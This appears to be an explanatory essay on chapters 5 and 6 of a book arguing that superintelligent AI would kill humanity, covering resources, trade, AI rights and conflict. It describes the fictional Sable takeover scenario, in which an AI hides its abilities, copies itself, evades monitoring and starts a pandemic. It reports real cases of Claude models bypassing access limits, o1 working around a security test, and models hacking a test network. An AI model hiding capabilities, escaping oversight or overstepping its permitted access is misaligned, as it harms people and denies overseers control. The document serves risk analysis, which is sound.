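# "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" on why a superintelligence would not spare humanity

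## The book's argument and why an indifferent AI would take what people need

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Little, Brown and Company published it on September 16, 2025, and it became a New York Times best seller. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and has argued the book's thesis for almost two decades. Soares is MIRI's president. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, credits him with about half the work of making Yudkowsky's style readable for a popular audience.

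Two chapters deal with what a superintelligence would do to people. Chapter 5, *Its Favorite Things*, covers why an AI would wipe people out even though the universe is large and people might be worth trading with. Chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, covers its ability to do so, particularly how an AI stuck inside a computer could beat humanity in a fight.

Both rest on a premise from chapter 4, that training does not give an AI the goals its makers intend. Developers can reward an AI for behaving well, but they cannot write a goal into it, and many different goals would produce the same good behavior during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with more power than it had in training might pursue something as far from human flourishing as the artificial sweetener sucralose is from sugar. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers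 intended and from what is good for people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, regards the foundations of the book's case as open. The discussion below covers what would happen if the premise were true and such an AI existed.

### The chain

With the premise in place, the argument has four links.

1. The AI wants things that people are no part of.
2. More matter and energy get it more of those things.
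3. People have nothing that it must buy from them.
4. It can win a conflict with them.

If all four hold, people survive only if the AI cares about them.

Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that it has a goal. *The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its position, defines having a goal as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the AI feels anything. The standard example is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win.

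Each step of the argument can be disputed separately. Someone might think that an AI would be content with little, that people could trade with it, that humanity could hold out in a fight against it, or that it would turn out to care slightly about us. Yudkowsky asks critics to keep these objections separate. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he complains that when he rebuts the claim that the solar system is big enough to share, people answer that AIs will love us like parents, and when he rebuts that, they go back to the size of the solar system. His complaint is fair, but the argument needs every step to hold, so a critic has to refute only one.

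### Why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

Chapter 5 opens with a parable about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about having the right number of stones in their nests, such as forty-one. A reader's post in LessWrong's *iabied misc discussion thread* quotes the lesson Yudkowsky and Soares draw on page 82, that most alien species would not fill their homes with large prime numbers of stones if they could arrange things exactly as they liked, because there are so many other things to want. In the same way, they argue, most powerful AIs produced by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people, even though that preference seems as natural to humans as the stones do to the aliens.

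The same reader objects that this only counts possibilities. A narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but that doesn't show that people aiming at it will miss, so the parable can't establish that AIs will have the wrong goals. The objection is correct, which is why the argument needs chapter 4. If an AI ends up with goals nobody intended, the parable gives some reason to think they won't be aimed at human welfare, though goals can be unintended without being random. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complains more broadly that the book offers vague theory illustrated by lengthy parables where a reader would expect evidence. That complaint is fair when applied to the nest parable, which vividly illustrates a claim about how widely goals vary but includes no measurements to support it.

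*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's website, argues that people are almost never the most efficient means for an AI to reach its alien goals, and uses an AI that prizes symmetry as an example. The argument responds to real proposals. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans for being good simplifiers, and Elon Musk's company xAI hopes to stay safe by making its AI care about truth and curiosity.

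*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that loved symmetry would have better options than keeping people, even though people are bilaterally symmetrical and manufacture a lot of wheels. The atoms in a human body would make objects more symmetrical than the body itself, and purpose-built factories would turn out symmetrical things faster than human civilization does. Even if the AI's notion of symmetry were so peculiar that human bodies scored very high, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so cloning the best specimen would beat keeping everyone else. Storing the clones compactly would also take fewer resources than letting them walk around freely. The book compares this with chicken farming. Farmers keep hens because they have no cheaper way to get eggs, but cost determines how the hens live. Pressure to treat them better comes from people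 who care about chickens for their own sake. The book concludes that to keep humans alive and well, an AI "has to care about us at least a little."

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* makes the same argument about human labor. In chess, a human and an AI together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. If a variety of perspectives helps, a superintelligence could design minds that are more varied than humans and cheaper to run.

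How soon this becomes true depends on technology. In a post called *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares concedes that the main reason people haven't disassembled cows for parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. By the same reasoning, people would be useful to an AI as long as it depended on power plants and chip factories that only people could run. So the efficiency claim is strong once a superintelligence has its own industry, but weaker before then.

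Having no use for people would not by itself give an AI a reason to kill them. In his post, Soares addresses why an AI would kill them anyway. He considers only an indifferent AI, one that neither likes nor dislikes people and does not value their survival for its own sake.

One reason an indifferent AI would not spare people is that they and the rest of the biosphere are usable energy and matter. Soares recalls from an old calculation, which he has not rechecked, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. An AI could collect that energy only once, and it is tiny next to the Sun's output. Soares replies that the Sun is the wrong comparison, because the AI can take both. What matters to an indifferent AI is whether the biosphere yields more energy than extracting it uses. Even a small early boost might let the AI launch probes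 sooner and reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

A superintelligence could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the light, the Earth would freeze, though people dispute whether it would leave a gap for the Earth or sell one. MIRI's statement adds that machinery that copies itself exponentially gives off heat and waste, and could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's post in the comments below it, finds this kind of industrial damage much more plausible than the Dyson sphere. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summed up the argument by saying that "we tend to die as a side effect."

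The other reason is that people could build a rival. Humanity alone may be no danger to a superintelligence, but people who have just built one could build another with different goals. Soares expects that taking people apart would be easier than protecting every piece of infrastructure from whatever they build next, or monitoring them closely enough that they could never try.

Christiano doubts that this motive would matter much to a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. These replies look right about how few resources are needed, and they suggest that fear of a rival matters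 most early on, while the AI is still vulnerable. But an AI that is indifferent in Soares's sense gives no weight to people, so it has no reason to use even a tiny amount of resources to keep them alive under guard. Christiano concludes that when the amount is this small, the faintest preference for or against people would decide the outcome. His argument is about whether the AI would be indifferent at all, a question Soares explicitly says he doesn't try to settle in his post.

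### Why the authors expect no AI that stops at "enough"

This argument assumes that the AI keeps wanting more. Many human wants can be satisfied. A diver who loses her air supply will fight to reach the surface, but she does not stockpile oxygen once she gets there. Perhaps an AI could similarly get what it wants from a single power plant and leave the rest alone.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one open-ended preference among many is enough to keep an AI from leaving us alone. Suppose the AI values $n$ things, and its total satisfaction is $U = u_1(r_1) + \dots + u_n(r_n)$, where $r_i$ is the amount of resources it spends on thing $i$. If every term but one stops increasing after some amount, each further unit of matter or energy still raises $U$ through the remaining term. The messier the AI's goals, the more terms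 there are, and the more likely it is that at least one never stops increasing.

Goals that sound finite can also be open-ended. An AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI that did stop could still be dangerous to people, because it might stop only after using up one solar system, and it would start on Earth. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wishes them harm.

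The sum rests on an unstated assumption that nothing in the AI's preferences counts against expansion itself. A built-in dislike of having large effects would add a negative term. In the 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replies that a goal ranging over the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to bound it in space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce the unbounded kind. He supports this conjecture with theory and analogy, but no experiment. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which of an AI's wants take few resources to satisfy, and satisfy them. If the book's claim about open-ended preferences is right, this could make a weaker AI easier to live with but still leave a superintelligence plenty to gain from expansion.

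Yudkowsky and Soares think the market would stop developers from simply building a lazy AI. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards noticing a mistake, backing up and trying another way. His example in 2024 was OpenAI's model o1, which got around a broken part of a security test to complete the task.

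Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes more recent cases that fit the pattern, in which Claude models worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Claude bypassed token or fee requirements to reach data and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

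These cases are decent evidence for the commercial part of the argument, since a company that says it wants its models to respect limits still ended up with models that sometimes break them. The cases are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. An agent with a small, finite task will also get past obstacles, and none of the four kinds of behavior that Anthropic lists involves accumulating resources without end. The cases also don't show whether the habit would survive better training or grow into something else in a far more capable system.

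Suppose, though, that a large international project set commercial pressure aside and trained an AI to be lazy, penalizing it whenever it tried harder than a task required. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this would produce a surface patch, which would not last once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer and modify itself. Its central reason is close to Yudkowsky's point about simplicity. It concludes from research so far that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too hard, and build nothing that pushes harder". It gives the simplified example of a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a tireless servant. He might well do it, since that would be the last work he ever had to do. *Can we just make it lazy?* gives the technical version, that AIs which satisfice, or accept any option that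 clears some bar instead of looking for the best one, are not a stable equilibrium. Building a second AI that maximizes clears the bar, so satisficing does not rule this out.

A lazy AI has no particular reason to build a successor that isn't lazy if easier options are also good enough. The argument about successors therefore shows only that laziness doesn't rule out building one, which is weaker than showing that a lazy AI would. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that this is bad enough, because a lazy superintelligence would face the choice over and over and would have to build such a successor only once.

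## Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth's sunlight or trade for it

An AI with an open-ended goal would try to collect as much sunlight as it could, but very little of the Sun's light falls on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay to answer effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They commonly claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The claim relies on Earth being too small to bother with, not on the AI caring about people.

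### What the sunlight would cost

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disk of area $\pi R^2$, where $R$ is its radius. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the Sun. With $R$ = 6.37 million meters and $d$ = 150 billion meters, Earth blocks a fraction

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

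of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same fraction of Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault won't send someone 77 dollars just because he has 170 billion.

Yudkowsky concludes only that being able to spare something easily is no reason to give it away unless the giver also wants to. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere would leave an AI with slightly fewer resources, and an AI that cares about nothing on Earth would get nothing in return. He doesn't mean the analogy to suggest that Arnault has never done any good, and he accepts that Arnault could spend 77 dollars on anything he liked. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion 77-dollar gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend 77 dollars on.

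Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This figure leaves out farms and everything else people need, but it shows that whether an AI wants to keep people alive matters much more than how much energy it has.

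The 77 dollars also depends on how the AI builds the gap. Because Earth moves around the Sun, a fixed gap would have to be a ring along the whole orbit. The ring would take up a fraction $R/d$ of the sphere, about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 7 million dollars on Arnault's scale. A swarm of separate collectors could move aside as Earth passed and lose only the 77 dollars' worth of light, but the AI would have to keep steering them and clearing away broken ones. Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light. Because the Sun is a wide disk, a gap close to it would have to be larger, and the AI would need more collectors farther out to catch the light that missed Earth.

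None of this changes the result for an indifferent AI, which would refuse to pay 77 dollars as readily as 7 million. But the amount could matter a lot if the AI cared slightly about people.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

If an AI won't give the sunlight away, people might try to buy it. Yudkowsky compares this to raising the 77 dollars by selling Arnault an Oreo. Arnault may even value the cookie at more than 77 dollars, but he won't pay that much while a shop sells the same cookie for less.

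People who expect a superintelligence to trade with humanity often cite comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labor | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
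| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but in the time it needs to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns. In the time Sylvania needs to make one hotdog, it could make only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog therefore leaves both better off, and here the price is two.

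The arithmetic is right, but it only compares trading with not trading. It assumes that both countries survive and keep what they have either way, so it doesn't cover the case where Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Sylvania saves five hours by trading, but the arithmetic would also hold if its people produced too little to feed themselves.

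Yudkowsky's example of that last problem is horses, which could be sent to the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the cost of the hay it needs to live. The number of horses in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the 1910s and about 1960 and has partly recovered since, largely because people enjoy riding.

Horses are not a counterexample to Ricardo, though, because they never traded with anyone. Their owners decided what happened to them. Yudkowsky is also imprecise when he writes that Ricardo's Law doesn't say Europe could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. Ricardo's model does imply that if the alternative is no trade, but it doesn't show whether Europe could get even richer by taking the land. A conqueror would still want each territory to produce what it is relatively best at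 making, but the conquered people would benefit only if the conqueror wanted them to. This correction doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion, which requires that theft can be more profitable than trade even when trade is profitable.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of how large the difference could be. Suppose a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But with the 10,000 joules that the person used on one video, the AI could have made 500. Taking the person's energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as trading, so if a failed attempt cost it only the trade, it would try at any odds better than one in a thousand. (The post says one in fifty thousand, which doesn't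 follow from its own numbers.)

More generally, an indifferent AI prefers trade when

$$G > V - C$$

where $G$ is everything it would gain by trading with people, $V$ is what it could do with their resources if it had them, and $C$ is the cost of taking them, including the risk of failure. Comparative advantage shows that $G$ can be positive. People who think trade would protect us have to show that $G$ is large, or that $C$ is.

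### Whether people would have anything to sell

People often dismiss trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants, but the reason we don't may be that we can't bargain with them. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping other insects off crops, or moving out of the kitchen. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might clear the crumbs from a cafeteria floor for five dollars' worth of sugar, less than a human cleaner charges. Nobody can force ants to do this work. The obstacle to trade is that people can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and ants couldn't keep a bargain anyway. An AI could talk to people, so the obstacle would disappear.

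This is a good objection to the slogan, but it helps people less than it seems to. Ants can do things that humans can't, while a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything. Being able to communicate isn't enough if the buyer can build a machine that does the job with fewer resources. People can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, but have mostly owned these animals and bred them to be more useful.

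The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to punish a theft. The AI gains $E_a$ from buying, gains $S_a$ from unpunished theft, and loses $P_a$ from punished theft, with $S_a > E_a > -P_a$. People lose $H_h$ if they let a theft go and $C_h$ if they punish it. They punish theft only if $C_h < H_h$, and the AI, knowing this, buys the zinc in exactly that case.

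A superintelligence might be too strong to punish, so Thompson removes people's protections one by one. If there are rival AIs, people can move their production to a less greedy one, and the threat of losing them restrains the AI they live under. If one AI rules everywhere, it never trades, because taking part of people's output is better for it than paying. But it may tax people instead of taking everything. Suppose it gets $S_a$ by taking everything once and $s_a$ in each later period, when people have little reason to work, or $T_a$ every period by taxing them. If it values next period's income at $\delta$ times this period's, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, taxing is better when

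$$\frac{T_a}{1-\delta} \geq S_a + \frac{\delta s_a}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta(S_a - s_a) \geq S_a - T_a$$

For example, if $S_a$ is 100, $T_a$ is 60 and $s_a$ is 20, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least one half. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan.

In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to steal. People can then produce only what they need to live on. Since the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, it pays in advance if it is patient enough and ignores them if it isn't. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

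The weak point is the assumption that $T_a$ is larger than $s_a$, meaning that the AI gets more from people it leaves to work than it could get after robbing them. That is reasonable for a king and his peasants. But if the AI could clear people off the land and run better mines there itself, $s_a$ would be larger than $T_a$. The condition would then fail for every $\delta$ below 1, and a more patient AI would have more reason to steal. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, which is the point in dispute. For an AI that needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests that they could bribe it to do less damage, but doesn't explain what they could offer.

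*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, looks more closely at when human work would keep its value. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at every job. If it is short of computer chips, every hour of computing it spends steering repair robots is an hour it can't spend finding primes, so it may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers. But people need energy to live, not chips, so if the AI is short of energy, it does better to do the work itself, using less energy than people would. It then has an incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark."

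An AI would build a Dyson sphere because it was short of energy, so on this account the AI in Yudkowsky's essay has no reason to hire anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead. That could well happen for a while, but an AI that can build its own chip factories can turn matter and energy into chips. In the long run it would again be short of matter and energy, which people also use.

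In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan raised two more problems with Salib. Wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, and explaining a job to a human could take the AI more effort than the job was worth. To illustrate the second, Filan imagined server racks so delicate that a person could touch some parts with one kind of broom but not another. Salib agreed that both problems could happen. The second is the ant problem again, since being able to talk doesn't help much if the buyer has to spend too long explaining the job.

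### Whether legal rights could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein mainly propose changing the law before AIs become too powerful. At present an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can shut it down or retrain it if its goals are wrong. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, and people a reason to strike before it does. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with peace than if both attacked.

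A peace treaty wouldn't remove the incentive to attack, because if either side broke the treaty, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

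Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the numbers are only illustrative, but the logic also has limits. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so each side has to trust the other to keep the peace. The deals also can't have a known end. Salib agreed with Filan that if both sides could foresee a time when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then and have a reason to start it now. The model also leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But it could mean that no number would be enough. If each deal is worth $\delta$ times the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about 20 percent a year. A patient AI might do that, but the condition is stricter than just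 expecting 1,667 deals.

Salib and Goldstein intend the proposal mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. If the first AI that people consider for rights can already overpower them with almost no losses, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to win so easily, because people who were losing could destroy their own resources out of spite. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over.

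Earth's small share of the Sun's light does help the case for a trade. If a fight would deprive the AI of more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it expects to get from the Sun, it would do better to leave Earth its light in exchange for peace. But people could do the most damage early, while the AI still depended on their power plants and factories. It would build the Dyson sphere later, when they might be able to do almost no damage, so it would have to keep the promise after the reason for making it had gone.

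Salib answers that strong countries often leave weak ones alone. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests that strong countries hold back because most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader has to win over or rebuild, and because the invader's own public may object. An AI that could replace both the workers and the infrastructure with something better wouldn't have those reasons to hold back.

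In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't count on being protected by property rights that AIs establish among themselves. AIs might not need such rights, because there might be only one dominant AI, or several that merge or build a joint successor. If there were many, they could respect one another's property rights and ignore those of humans. Taking from humans wouldn't necessarily make AIs distrust one another, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he would rob his neighbors. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge one another by how they treated people. Humans couldn't join an arrangement based on such inspection, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy mind from one designed to cheat them.

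This is a convincing reply to anyone who assumes that law among AIs would automatically cover people. It is less convincing against Salib and Goldstein, who want the shared institutions in place while people still run the courts. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect those institutions to collapse. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they predict that humans would soon be in charge. But mice can't read a contract or notice that someone has broken it, so the example assumes a very wide gap in ability. The reply also depends on AIs being able to read each other's minds. If they couldn't, an AI that robbed the weakest party would give the next weakest reason to worry that it would be robbed next.

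Some of these disagreements are economic and concern $G$ and $V$, namely whether people's work would be worth more than their upkeep, and whether an AI would run short of chips or of energy. Yudkowsky has the better case on these in the long run, because an AI that can build its own workers and factories has less and less to gain from ours. The dispute over whether courts, threats or spite could restrain an AI concerns $C$, which depends on how wide the gap in power would be. People with nothing to sell could still bargain if they could do enough damage. Without that power, even valuable skills would protect them only until the AI found a better use for what they own.

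## Whether humanity would lose a conflict

How much people could ask for in return for peace depends on how much damage they could do in a war. In chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could do very little damage. They expect readers to object that an AI stuck inside a computer can't threaten anyone, that the weapons it might use sound like science fiction, and that inventing them would take a long time.

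### Predicting who wins without predicting how

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. This is their reply to a common doubt that an AI could beat humanity if nobody can explain exactly how. Almost anyone who plays chess against Stockfish can predict that they will lose, but nobody can say which moves it will make, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does.

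The lack of a plan is no reason to expect humanity to win, but it doesn't follow that the AI would win. Stockfish has a long record of beating people at chess when both sides start with equal pieces. A grandmaster can beat it if it starts with enough of its pieces missing, and a superintelligence would start with no army and no factories, running on computers that people own. The disagreement is about the extent to which better thinking can make up for a bad starting position.

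Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs watching Spanish ships arrive. The Aztecs vastly outnumbered the crews and were fighting at home. They could see that the Spanish built bigger boats, but nothing they knew would have let them work out what a gun was. Kraus quotes another of the book's comparisons, "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military."

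Unknown technology favors whoever understands the world better, because each side can prepare only for weapons it can imagine. If one side knows everything the other knows and more, it can anticipate the other's weapons and still have some that the other has never thought of. In a conflict with a superintelligence, the surprises would therefore mostly fall on humanity, although people usually cite uncertainty about what it could invent as a reason for doubt. The argument assumes that powerful weapons remain to be discovered, which seems safe given how much technology has changed since 1825.

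One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, points out that Hernán Cortés and his men mostly fought with swords and spears like the Aztecs', but made of better materials. This reader thinks Cortés won mainly through discipline, tactics and a gift for making allies. Another suspects survivorship bias, since people remember the few adventurers who got lucky and forget many others who were just as able. If the first reader is right, Cortés is a better example of a small force getting local people to fight for it than of one winning with vastly superior weapons, and an AI on a server would need local help too.

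### From a computer to physical power

An AI that can do skilled work online can gain physical power by first earning money. It can use the money to rent more computers and to hire people, who may not know who is paying them, to run machines for it until it has robots of its own. With laboratories and factories, it can then develop technology that nobody else has. On Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that an AI as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now, which would probably give it "a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world."

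Chapters 7 to 9 tell such a story about Sable, an AI made by the fictional company Galvanic. Sable spends sixteen hours thinking on 200,000 chips at once. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person would need at least fourteen thousand years to think that much. Sable drifts into thinking in its own language, and an alarm that Galvanic had tested on earlier models fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. It steals a copy of itself, runs the copy unwatched, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space. In *Why did you write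 the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the exact technologies of chapter 9 speculative, but they consider it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

The video channel AI in Context retold the story with an AI closer to current ones. This AI reasons in words and runs as many separate copies instead of one huge mind. The channel's creators think more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough.

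Kraus reads the story as a list of places where people could have stopped Sable. Galvanic could have investigated when Sable started thinking in a language nobody understood, or guarded the files Sable copied, and the labs could have had better security. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI with one path blocked would find another, just as Stockfish would. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because no number of blocked paths could count against it. It is more useful to look at how hard each step is for real AIs.

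The best evidence so far is about AI breaking into computers. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network only in April.

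Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

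The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top class, Elite. So current models can already do one of the things Sable does, at least when nobody is trying to stop them. Keeping control of a network after its owners have noticed is harder, and the Zero Energy test did not measure this because the network had no owners.

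### Winning by numbers

An AI might not have to be a superintelligence to defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs of roughly human ability could do so through their numbers. He assumes that training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so after training, its makers can use the same computers to run many copies. If training took $T$ units of computing and one copy needs $r$ units a year, they can run $T/r$ copies for a year. Using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of $T$ and $r$, Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware, or find ways to run more copies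 on the hardware they had.

The Zero Energy results give some idea of what such labor costs. Based on its median time and price, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. A million dollars would buy about 90,000 hours of skilled hacking, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person.

Karnofsky agrees that things would be harder for the AIs if people responded by switching off the servers, but he expects the AIs to behave well until they had a real chance of winning. Meanwhile, people would put them in charge of more and more of the economy because that would be profitable. The AIs might then be able to build up everything else they needed from a fairly modest amount of property that people couldn't shut down.

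For this argument to hold, AIs could be less capable than Yudkowsky and Soares assume, but they would have to coordinate much more, because hundreds of millions of copies would have to work together against people. Another reader on Astral Codex Ten notes that two copies of the chess program Stockfish play to beat each other, even though they are identical. Copies that see different things might also struggle to predict each other's actions.

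### Time, warning signs and other AIs

Chips switch so much faster than neurons fire that an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. But experiments and factories would still take time. Suppose that 80 percent of the time needed to develop a new weapon is spent thinking, and 20 percent is spent waiting for experiments and building equipment. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster, the thinking shrinks to 0.08 percent of the original time but the other 20 percent remains, so the whole project takes about a fifth as long.

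Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that an AI could also shorten the waiting. It could replace some experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin for error to work even where it was unsure. It would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed things up a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. His doubt is reasonable, though the argument doesn't depend on everything happening overnight. Sable's plague lasts for years, and delay helps people only if they realize there is something to stop.

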